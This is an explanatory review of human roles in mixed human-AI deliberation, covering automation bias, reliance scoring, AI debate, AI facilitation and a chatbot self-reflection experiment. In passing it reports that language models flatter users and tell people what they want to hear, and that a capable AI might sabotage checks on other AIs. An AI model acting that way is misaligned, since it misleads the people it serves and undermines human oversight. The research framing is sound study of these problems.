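# Human participation in mixed human-AI deliberation

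## What people do in discussions that include AI

In mixed deliberation, people and AI systems both take part in a discussion that leads to a judgement or decision. Participants give and weigh reasons for and against the options before anyone settles the matter. A vote without prior discussion is not deliberation, and neither is a chat that nobody expects to reach a conclusion. The AI may draft a statement that a divided group could sign, join the group as a member, or argue a case to the people who must decide it. In some arrangements, AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little prompting) do all the talking while a person watches.

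Every discussion that includes AI follows a protocol, the fixed rules for who speaks when, who sees what, and how the group decides. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform on which researchers build a protocol by ordering stages such as a page of instructions, a comprehension check, a survey, a timed group chat, and an election. They can sort participants so that each group contains opposing views, and they can choose whether the AI sees participants' survey answers. In twelve months of public access, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments on the platform, with 9,195 participants. The order of the stages affects what an experiment can show. For example, researchers have a record of what participants would have decided alone only if participants write down their answers before hearing from the AI.

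### Three roles for people

A discussant takes part in both the conversation and the decision. Suppose five strangers open a link to a Deliberate Lab session on whether their town should close its main street to cars. One of them reads the rules, passes the comprehension check, receives the pseudonym Anonymous Owl and waits for the other four to arrive. A large language model acts as AI facilitator in the chat, steering how the group talks without supplying the answer. When two members get stuck on delivery vans, the model prompts the Owl, who has been silent so far, for a view. The Owl turns out to run a shop on the street. All five vote when the timer runs out.

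A human judge decides which side of an argument between AIs is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a person who asks two AI agents where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the agent for Alaska points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The agent for Bali replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each of these statements would have changed the judge's decision, so the debate continues until one agent has nothing to add that is likely to change the judge's mind.

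An overseer watches AI agents at work and can correct or stop them. Deliberate Lab lets experimenters fill a discussion with AI agents and monitor them on a panel that lists each call to the model. If an agent keeps repeating an argument, the experimenter can pause it, rewrite its instructions and let it continue. The experimenter doesn't contribute to the discussion or vote in it, but is responsible for how it runs.

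One person can hold more than one of these roles. In each, the person must decide whether to accept what the AI produces, whether it offers an opinion as a group member, makes a closing point as a debater or delivers finished work as an agent. Much of the evidence on mixed deliberation therefore comes from research on how people take advice.

### Where the subject comes from

The oldest source is research on cockpit automation. Airlines automated flight tasks to reduce human error, and psychologists then found pilots making a new kind of error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Later research on human-agent teams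 treated the machine as a colleague instead of an instrument, and found that people need to be able to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. Public deliberation is a separate tradition, in which organisers bring ordinary citizens together to discuss a public question under set rules. The Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts statements a divided group might endorse, belongs to this tradition. The role of judge comes from AI safety research. Irving and his colleagues worried that people cannot check an advanced AI's answers on hard tasks, so they proposed training two AIs to argue against each other, with a human picking the winner. The proposal depends on their claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They called this an empirical question and left the tests with human judges to others. Among the results so far, *Humans Correct Their Judgments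 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a rise in judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks sway the verdict.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both problems predate language models. Human-factors researchers call them misuse and disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a real case of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the controllers' potential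 benefit.

These two definitions depend only on the outcome, so a person who follows wrong advice that nobody could have caught has over-relied, though it would be odd to blame them. Automation bias is narrower: the tendency to accept automated advice and neglect evidence against it. The classic account comes from a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which traced the errors to people using the machine's cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors when they follow the machine's recommendation although other information contradicts it.

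Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only when evidence contradicting the machine is within the person's reach. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction while the instruments contradict it shows automation bias, but a pilot who has no such warning available does not. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form, where the person never consults the evidence, from a strong form, where the person knows of it and defers to the machine anyway. Getting people to check the evidence may cure the weak form, but it can do little for someone who has already looked.

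In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which the bias caused errors even though overall performance improved. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation, keeping a symbol on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced the events, and they knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

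The students in Skitka's study relied on the aid instead of checking for themselves, even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed on average that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. These figures do not support the explanation that they relied on the aid because they overrated it, at least for this group.

In a follow-up, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a group will catch what one person misses, but the test was hard because the second crew member also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later reviewed such experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. The bias matters most for overseers,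 whose role is to control the AI. As Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, it erodes a person's ability to control such a system in any meaningful way.

### Scoring how people use advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or override it, which gives four outcomes. Their names in the table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

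| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows** | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) |
| **The person overrides** | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. As a measure, it is the share of all cases in which the person either follows right advice or corrects wrong advice. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and the person follows a share *f* of the right advice and corrects a share *c* of the wrong advice, then

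score = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who overrides a wrong answer necessarily chooses the right one, so the score equals the person's accuracy. With more than two options, a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another, so only overrides that end in the right answer count toward the score.

In a hypothetical example, an AI advises three people on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 75 of them. Ines always follows the AI. Tomas follows 80% of the right advice and overrides 50% of the wrong advice. Ruth follows 95% of the right advice and overrides 40% of the wrong advice.

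| | Right advice followed (of 75) | Wrong advice corrected (of 25) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Tomas | 60 | 12.5 | 72.5 |
| Ruth | 71.25 | 10 | 81.25 |

Ines, who follows the AI's advice without exercising judgement, gets more answers right than Tomas, who catches half of the AI's mistakes. Tomas corrects 12.5 wrong answers but rejects 15 right ones. Right advice is three times as common as wrong advice here, so rejecting one percentage point of the right advice loses three times as many correct answers as catching one percentage point of the wrong advice gains. If he still caught half of the mistakes, he would have to follow more than 83% of the right advice to beat Ines. With an AI that is right in 95 cases out of 100, he would have to follow more than 97% of it.

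So the score can rise because people have started to follow all advice, and it does not measure whether they can tell good advice from bad. A simple measure of that is the gap between how often a person follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The gap is zero for Ines, who follows all of both, 30 percentage points for Tomas (80 minus 50), and 35 for Ruth (95 minus 60). Ruth's high score comes partly from telling good advice from bad slightly better than Tomas does, and partly from trusting the AI more. The comparison between Ines and Tomas is more worrying, because Ines does not discriminate at all.

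Counting only caught errors would mislead in the other direction. Someone who overrides the AI every time catches all 25 of its mistakes but scores only 25. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test of these skills must measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

The problem has also appeared in an experiment. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 adults with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details, each with an explanation, which were meant to help them spot its mistakes. This second group judged more cases correctly, 66.9% compared with 61.8%. They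 followed more of the right advice (77.4% compared with 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%). Discrimination, measured by the gap described above, therefore barely differed, at 12.8 points compared with 11.6. The difference in following right advice is solid, but the difference in overriding wrong advice rests on only a quarter of the cases and could be chance. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice, since they would have been right 75% of the time.

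Agreeing with the AI is also different from relying on it. If a buyer already thinks a car is overpriced and the AI then gives the same verdict, a measure that only compares the final decision with the advice counts the buyer as having followed it, even though it changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers were split on how to handle this. Ten studies used that kind of measure. Another ten looked at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. They measured how often people switched when they had been wrong and the AI right, and how often they kept their answer when they had been right and the AI wrong. The remaining two measured how far the AI dominated the final decision, for better or worse.

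To measure whether people switch answers or hold firm, researchers need each person's own first answer. In 20 of the 22 studies, they collected it by having people decide, see the advice and then decide again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this line of work to older psychology experiments on human advice, in which the person who receives the advice is called a "judge" even when there is no debate to rule on. The equivalent for a group discussion is to have every member write down an answer before the talk begins, and the protocol has to include this step.

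All these scores also require a correct answer to check against, and Raees and Papangelis note that most of the research uses tasks that have one. The scores work well enough for a judge ruling on a disputed fact. But nobody has a correct answer for the five people deciding about their main street, so a researcher studying them has to measure something else, such as whether the members endorse the outcome or how far their views moved.

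## Four views on what the human part should be

What a researcher should measure depends on people's role in the discussion, and there are four main views on what that role should be. The first is to train people to work with AI. The second is to design the protocol so that ordinary people do well with little training. The third is to use human judgement only where it makes the answer more accurate and let the AI decide the rest. The fourth is to never let AI be a deliberator, however good it becomes.

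### Train the people

Armies, hospitals and airlines train whole teams as well as individuals, and decades of research suggest that this improves performance. An expert committee of the US National Academies reviewed that research in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), with military teams in mind, and argued that the training has to change when an AI joins. People see AI teammates as fundamentally different from human ones and work with them differently. Their expectations are also often wrong, because many want an AI teammate to be at least as good as a human, but the systems the committee knew could not do much basic teamwork.

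The committee wanted researchers to adapt three established team-training methods. Procedural training repeats a standard routine until the team follows it reliably, and cross-training teaches each member the duties of the others. Perturbation training deliberately disrupts the task so the team has to adapt. In some direct comparisons, it has worked better than cross-training, and it is also suited to reducing over-reliance on AI. The committee recommended practising with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that a team still functions when the system fails.

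Language models have added another reason for training, because habits formed with human colleagues can mislead people who work with AI. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, point out that an AI agent may give way in a conflict where a person would object, may tell people what they want to hear, and cannot take full responsibility for a decision. They also see the opposite danger, that people who treat the AI as a fixed tool leave much of its ability unused.

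The National Academies committee acknowledged that it knew of no training resources made specifically for human-AI teams, and it expected that many of the old methods might not carry over. Because AI systems keep changing, any course would need constant revision. The committee also listed the AI's poor grasp of natural language as an obstacle to training. That obstacle has eased, since people can now talk a plan through with a language model, but this does not settle what people should learn.

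### Design the protocol so that people need little training

Since a whole electorate cannot go through team training, the alternative is to arrange the discussion so that unprepared people still reason well together. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for this approach to public decisions in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. Citizens who discuss an issue under good rules learn about it, moderate their views and become more willing to accept outcomes they did not want. But a citizens' assembly typically seats only 50 to 200 people and needs trained facilitators, a venue and money. Online forums have room for everyone, but without careful moderation they often turn hostile or split into like-minded camps.

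Enríquez and colleagues want AI to do much of the work of those scarce facilitators. It would prompt people to reflect, group thousands of comments into themes and keep the exchange civil, at little extra cost for each additional participant. Simple rules also help. Pol.is, a platform on which people vote on one another's statements, limits how much each user can post and allows no direct replies. But Enríquez and colleagues insist that the AI must not reach the conclusion for people. It may find agreement among statements that participants wrote, but an AI that writes the consensus statement itself risks taking over their part.

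With the Habermas Machine, participants submit their opinions separately. The AI drafts statements and predicts how each person would rank them, and the participants then criticise the winning draft and receive a revision, without ever talking to one another. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) defend this form of mediation in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, partly because it is fast. They describe how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States took 20 years to work out a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys, in a process that was widely praised. In their view, people still make the decision, because the AI only makes proposals, which participants can amend or reject.

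Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet may not build trust, empathy or reciprocity, and that a policy may be harder to carry out without these. They reply that a decision can affect far more people than took part in the discussion. The benefits of meeting in person go to the participants, so they have to be weighed against the disadvantages for everyone who doesn't take part.

Irving and his colleagues left others to test debate before lay judges, which similarly assumes that the judge has to follow the argument but needn't know the subject. Enríquez and colleagues are also cautious about facilitation, because its parts have worked in carefully designed settings, which does not show that they work reliably elsewhere. Language models tend to flatter their users, and their summaries underrepresent minority views. People who let an AI form their opinions may also become worse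 at reasoning for themselves. As safeguards, Enríquez and colleagues would make AI help optional and have the AI offer several options instead of one recommendation.

### Use human judgement where it adds accuracy

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), start instead from the problem that people have to check the output of AI systems that are often better at checking than they are. They built an AI that judges whether sentences written by another AI are true. It was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate than people when its own confidence was low. They therefore accepted its confident verdicts and gave people the other cases. This combination was more accurate than either the AI or people alone.

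For this to work, people need to beat the AI only on the cases they receive, so they can be worse overall and still improve the result. Unlike members of an assembly, they are not asked to represent a point of view or to learn from the exercise.

Jain and colleagues give several reasons why people should stay involved as AI improves. AI ability is uneven, so a system that has mastered a field may still fail on particular problems in it. A more capable AI might also sabotage checks on other AIs. And human values keep changing, so somebody has to ask people what they want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are, by definition, more accurate about their own preferences. This last reason differs in kind from the others, because even if an AI could predict very well how the shopkeepers on a main street feel about closing it to cars, only the shopkeepers could confirm the prediction.

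The method needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which not every system is. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that complementarity is a "moving target", because once their human raters had practised, the assistance that had helped them no longer did, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning made them less accurate. They expect that, by default, AI alone will come to outperform people and AI together, in which case, they write, there is little rationale for keeping people in most decisions. On this view, people have a place for as long as they improve the result, which is a weak guarantee for anyone who thinks citizens have a right to decide.

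### Keep AI out of the deliberator's seat

Lowry Pressly, a political theorist at Stanford, argues that democratic deliberation needs partners of equal standing and that an AI cannot be one, however accurate it is. In a workshop draft, *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) sets aside the faults of present systems and imagines Citibot, a publicly owned AI that is free to everyone, patient, well informed and at least as good at deliberating as people are. A king can have an excellent discussion of taxes with an adviser, but it is not democratic because the two are not equals. Pressly argues in four steps that Citibot cannot be an equal partner either.

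The argument begins with the claim that people who take each other's reasons seriously recognise that they might have been in the other's position, and nobody could have been born a computer program. Taken literally, this would also count against deliberation between people, since it isn't clear that anyone could have been born as somebody else. Pressly considers the reply that imagining the other's position is enough, and answers that partners must recognise each other as similar creatures, exposed to the power of the state and of other people. That is a better reason, but it makes the point about birth unnecessary, and the argument then depends mainly on its steps about power and law.

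On power, Pressly observes that people can open and close Citibot when they like, and that Citibot cannot do the same to them. This is true of a private chat, but participants in a group with a fixed protocol usually have no such control. On Deliberate Lab, the experimenter has it. The agent is still not an equal, because the organiser has a power over it that no chair has over a human member, so the objection still applies in a different form. *Artificial Persons* (2026) supports Pressly's premise, tracing rough equality of power to facts of human life such as having a vulnerable body, a finite lifespan and no way to be in two places at once. But one response it explores is to rethink political philosophy for a society that includes artificial persons, whereas Pressly would exclude them from the deliberation.

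The step about law is the strongest. Citizens can demand reasons from one another because they will all have to live under the result. An AI's owners can modify or delete it, but nobody can punish it, and the law does not bind it as it binds a person. But this argument is about who may take part as an equal, and citizens also listen to people who do not, such as expert witnesses at citizens' assemblies. Few would turn away a foreign traffic engineer because the town's rules will never apply to her. The step therefore rules out membership and a vote for Citibot, but it still allows an AI to give evidence or run the meeting.

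The remaining step in Pressly's argument is that people share a world with each other, and Citibot does not share it. Passengers arguing on a bus cannot swipe each other away, and arguing reminds them that they have to govern themselves together. Enríquez and colleagues accept that meeting in person is the gold standard, but they cite evidence that well-designed online discussion can achieve comparable results and suggest that meeting online may reduce the influence of a speaker's status. Their reply addresses a worry about online discussion more than one about AI, because Pressly already grants that a person in a chatroom is present in the world in a way that an AI agent is not.

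These steps are most relevant to AI members and to agents that stand in for citizens. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues describe deliberation in which AI agents argue on behalf of their users, and acknowledge that its problems are poorly understood. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), part of the same line of work, notes one of those problems: agents assigned different political positions drift towards the model's own leanings as they debate.

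#### Is Citibot realistic?

Pressly assumes Citibot's skill for the sake of argument. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines whether current models have that skill, using 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents. The discussions covered 12 topics from citizens' assemblies and used 11 configurations of leading models. The agents matched people on the quality of the talk, such as respect and reason-giving. But their initial views were only about a third as diverse as those of human assembly members. Discussion then moved the agents further apart, while it usually brings people closer together. Giving the agents different personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

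Flechtner also measured how well each group reasoned together. For every pair of members, an index compares how far they agree about the considerations with how far they agree about the policies. A pair lowers the score if they share the same concerns but rank the policies in opposite orders, but not if they differ on both, because their different concerns explain their different rankings. Human assemblies reliably gain on this index when deliberation succeeds. The AI groups gained little, and mainly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones.

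Flechtner concludes that AI can support human reasoning on such problems but should not count as an autonomous deliberator. Pressly reaches much the same conclusion through an argument meant to hold for any model, whereas a better model could overturn Flechtner's finding. Flechtner's groups also contained no people, so they cannot show what one AI member does among four humans.

#### Does taking part educate citizens?

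Pressly also objects to people using AI agents even just for practice. Deliberation teaches people to be citizens, and Pressly thinks that writers on AI and democracy have neglected this. Ordinary people may come to seem slow and ill-informed next to an AI that never tires and always has the facts, and citizens may lose confidence in their ability to govern themselves. They may get worse at judging arguments if an AI does it for them, and less patient with neighbours who are confused or rude. They may also become ruder, because an AI keeps responding to insults that would make a person walk away.

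Pressly concedes that none of this is likely to be catastrophic and that AI can bring real benefits when it is used to collect and analyse public comments. Pressly still recommends precaution because habits are hard to reverse once formed.

These are predictions about behaviour, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside deliberation. Pressly cites a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output critically. Essay writing involves reflection, but it doesn't require listening to an opponent. The claim about impatience relies on analogies, such as how slow an old phone keypad feels after a touchscreen. Studies find that people treat chatbots worse than they treat other people, but the argument about rudeness requires that habit to carry over to how they treat each other.

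Enríquez and colleagues, however, describe an experiment in which AI suggestions for rephrasing messages improved mutual understanding between political opponents without changing their views on policy. In another, an AI that only asked questions made people's positions less extreme, mostly by getting them to consider other perspectives. Pressly answers that people may be learning to tolerate opinions as an AI words them, rather than the kind of people who hold them. Researchers could test this by bringing the same participants back for a discussion without AI.

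The argument also assumes that talking with AI displaces talking with people. Most citizens will never sit in an assembly, so an AI facilitator that lets thousands more of them deliberate with one another may increase the total amount of practice, even if each person gets a little less than an assembly member does. The total will fall if people take their political questions to Citibot instead of to their neighbours.

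Pressly disagrees with a popular compromise. According to Enríquez and colleagues, *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) proposes keeping language models away from formal democratic decisions but using them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and form groups. Pressly considers the informal sphere no safer, because that is where people acquire the habits they bring to formal decisions.

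### Tools that strengthen and tools that replace

DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, shares the worry about lost practice but thinks the answer depends on the tool. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* uses a test from David Krakauer, which is whether a person's ability remains when the tool is removed. People who learned arithmetic on an abacus can still calculate without one, so the abacus strengthened their ability. If the ability fades once the tool is gone, the tool was replacing it.

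Krakauer calls tools that strengthen people's own abilities "complementary". This can cause confusion because Jain and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean how well people and AI do together. A tool could raise a team's accuracy and still leave its human members less able than before.

DemocracyNext applies the test to seven capacities that deliberation exercises, with examples of each kind of tool.

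| Capacity | A tool that replaces it | A tool that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Tells participants what they probably think | Asks them to spell out their values |
| Reasoning | Weighs the competing positions for them | Turns a long information pack into audio or video |
| Dialogue | Writes their contribution | Asks what experience lies behind their view |
| Vulnerability | Softens harsh words before they arrive | Flags a strong objection that the group has passed over |
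| Collaboration | Sorts the talk into themes and hands back the result | Drafts a summary for participants to question and revise |
| Imagination | Supplies a picture of the future | Finds precedents from other places and periods |
| Facilitation | Decides who speaks and steers the talk | Reminds a novice facilitator who has not spoken |

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) proposes "AI Reflectors" meant to draw out a person's own considered judgement, which puts them on the strengthening side. But whether such a tool strengthens the human part depends on its design. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop a reflection tool used in Japanese assemblies, warns of "ventriloquism with good UX", in which the system composes a coherent opinion and the user mistakes it for their own.

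Automating transcription, translation and scheduling takes almost nothing away from participants. An automated first summary does part of their work, but they can still question it. At a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, held in seven languages, a facilitator reviewed the summaries before each member received one in their own language at the end of the day. DemocracyNext thinks no gain in speed makes up for what is lost when the whole job of making sense of the discussion is automated.

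DemocracyNext therefore disagrees with parts of the case for design. It doubts that the Habermas Machine's process counts as deliberation, because the participants never meet. It also criticises Stanford's online platform for giving everyone the same speaking time, since some people need longer to make a point. Enríquez and colleagues praise the same platform's automated turn-taking for giving everyone an equal chance to speak.

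DemocracyNext admits that few tools have been through Krakauer's test, so most of its classifications are informed guesses. It also acknowledges that losing one skill can make another possible, as a calculator may weaken mental arithmetic but allow more advanced mathematics. It offers no general rule for when to accept a tool that produces a better recommendation, but one that participants could only understand and not have reached themselves.

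### Which views fit together

These views can largely be combined. The five people discussing their main street could practise beforehand with an AI that is sometimes wrong. An AI facilitator could then run the session while another AI checks claims about traffic and passes the doubtful ones to a person. All five would still argue and vote. Rishub Jain and Sophie Bridgers, who led the DeepMind work on complementarity, also co-wrote the case for AI mediation. The two positions are compatible because the first mostly concerns questions of fact, such as a traffic count, and the second mostly concerns value judgements, such as how much a quiet street is worth.

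Training and the division of labour also support each other, up to a point. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone if the people have learned the strengths and weaknesses of both. But their own raters outgrew the help they were getting, so anyone who trains people also has to keep revising the tools.

Pressly's position is harder to combine with the rest. It rules out an AI member with a vote and counts against practising with an AI or letting one run the session. DemocracyNext would judge each tool by what the five could still do without it. The sharpest conflict is with the division of labour. If the AI is usually right when it is confident, leaving those cases to it improves today's decision but gives people less practice at making such decisions. An experiment can measure both effects, but a town would still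 have to decide which matters more.

Other disagreements turn on questions of fact, which experiments can help to answer:

1. Does preparing people beforehand improve the discussion and the teamwork? The case for training needs it to. If a good protocol does as well by itself, most of that effort is unnecessary.
2. Can people learn to reject wrong AI advice without also rejecting right advice? If training only makes them more suspicious, the protocol will have to protect them from over-reliance.
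3. When does human judgement still improve on the AI's own answer? The division of labour depends on finding those cases, and on their not disappearing as AI improves.
4. When an AI runs the discussion, do participants reason better, and who does the reasoning? Enríquez and colleagues expect AI to support people's thinking, while Pressly expects people to lose the habit.
5. Do AI members broaden a group's thinking or pull it towards the model's own views? Pressly would deny them a seat either way, but Flechtner's objection depends on the answer.
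6. Can people without expertise tell which side is right in a debate between AIs? The proposal to use lay judges fails if persuasive falsehoods win too often.
7. Can people supervise AI agents that deliberate among themselves? The more cases people leave to AI, the more depends on their noticing when the agents go wrong.

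## Does preparing people beforehand improve the discussion and the teamwork?

Preparation can get people ready to talk to each other or to work with an AI. In one large experiment, people who spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them questions then had somewhat better discussions. The experiments on preparing people to work with an AI are smaller, and most use games or simulated missions. In most of them, preparation had a clearer effect on how people used the AI than on the results.

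### Preparing people to talk to each other

Before an online deliberation, participants usually read a briefing text, pass a comprehension check and record their own view. None of these steps requires them to examine why they hold that view, and theorists disagree about whether doing so would help. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that much of the value of deliberation comes from people privately weighing an issue and imagining how others see it. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason mainly to defend themselves in arguments. On their account, someone who reflects alone, with nobody to object, will mostly find support for what they already believe.

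In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could supply some of the missing objections. They ran the experiment on Deliberate Lab with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. Li and colleagues asked nothing else at this stage, because more questions might have started people reflecting too early.

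For the next seven minutes, members of 128 groups each talked alone with the chatbot. Members of another 132 groups each did a written exercise with three questions: what their view was and the main consideration behind it, what they knew about the policy and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might argue. Members of the other 131 groups watched an unrelated YouTube video. The three members of each group then met in a text chat for ten minutes, with no AI present.

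The chatbot covered the same three questions in conversation. Its instructions were to stay neutral, reply in two or three sentences, and stop asking for reasons once the person had given a clear one. It could ask how the policy would work in practice, step by step. It could also raise a consideration from the other side, but not a string of objections, because that might make people defensive. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested a search they could do themselves. In the last minutes, it summed up the person's view.

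One participant supported the Medicaid rule because people who receive help should contribute something. The chatbot asked how that principle fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy before they can work. After some thought, the participant replied that the question seemed circular. In the group discussion, the same person said the rule might be unfair to people whose health kept them from working. Li and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it suggests how the method can work but not how often it does.

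### The Discourse Quality Index

Li and colleagues measured the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for coding political debate. It scores each message on seven dimensions of how people argue, not on whether their conclusions are right. The table applies Li and colleagues' version to two invented messages about closing a main street: "I want the street closed." and "Fair point about the vans. We could close it only after eleven, so that deliveries arrive first."

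| Dimension | Scale | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with what others have said | 0–1 | 0 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 0 | 2 |
| Content of justification (one group's interest, neutral, or the common good) | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for other people's proposals | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | 0 | 3 |
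| Attempts at compromise | 0–2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 11 |

A message that only states a position still gets 3 points, because neutral wording earns one point on each of three dimensions. A language model scored every message three times, and Li and colleagues combined the three results. A group's score is the average for its on-topic messages.

Because the index averages scores over messages, it gives higher scores to people who write fewer, fuller messages, even when the reasoning is the same. Someone who gives two complete reasons in one message gets 3 for justification, while someone who gives the same two reasons in separate messages gets 2 for each, which averages to 2.

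### What the chatbot changed

The next table gives the differences between conditions as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A two-sided group had at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy at the start.

| Comparison | All 391 groups | 303 two-sided groups | 88 one-sided groups |
|---|---|---|---|
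| Chatbot against video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot against written exercise | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written exercise against video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

Overall, the chatbot groups scored 0.23 points higher on the index than the video groups, about what a group would gain if one message in nine added a compromise proposal worth 2 points. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot made no difference. The chatbot's advantage over the written exercise is less certain, because it fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054) when Li and colleagues gave equal weight to each member instead of each message.

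The written exercise did not improve the discussion, but people who did it rated their own understanding of the policy lower than people who had watched the video did. This fits earlier research showing that people overestimate how well they understand things until they try to explain them. About 42% of those who did the written exercise admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22% of those who used the chatbot. Their views also became slightly more extreme, as Mercier and Sperber would predict. Making people aware of how little they know was not enough to improve their arguments. Those who admitted a gap justified their positions slightly less well afterwards, if anything.

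The chatbot succeeded where the same three questions on a page did not. It could follow up on people's answers, but it also presented opposing considerations, gave a closing summary and encouraged some people to look things up. More of its users reported searching for outside information. The experiment tested these features together, so it doesn't show which of them made the difference. This matters to DemocracyNext because it would count the questions as strengthening people's reasoning, but would be warier of a summary in which the chatbot does some of the reasoning for them.

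Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit occurs mainly in two-sided groups. This is plausible, because understanding the other side is more useful when someone from that side is in the room, but the evidence is weak. Among one-sided groups, the estimated advantage over the video was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.32. That interval includes 0.27, the estimate for two-sided groups. Most of the one-sided groups also discussed the same policy, the funding of public broadcasters, because few participants wanted to end that funding, so the topic might explain part of the difference.

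Group composition had a clearer effect. In groups of like-minded people, members' views became more extreme by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3 during the ten-minute discussion, while in two-sided groups they barely changed in extremity. The increase was smallest after preparation with the chatbot, but the differences between the three kinds of preparation could easily be due to chance. Organisers worried about polarisation will probably gain more from mixing people with opposing views than from preparing them beforehand.

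### The same model ran the chatbot and scored the talk

Li and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, both to talk with participants and to score their discussions, which could inflate the result. If the model gives higher scores to arguments worded like its own, and participants picked up some of its wording in seven minutes of conversation, their groups would score higher without reasoning any better.

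To check the scores, Li and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score everything again. The two sets of group scores correlated at 0.88. But Google made both Gemini and Gemma, so the two models may share preferences. Li and colleagues also had people apply the same rubric to 108 messages, with three raters per message. Among the 89 messages that both the raters and Gemma considered relevant, the total scores correlated at 0.70. Agreement was best on the level of justification (0.74), poor on the content of justifications (0.31) and almost absent on respect for groups (0.05). Most messages get the same score on respect for groups, so there is little variation for a correlation to capture.

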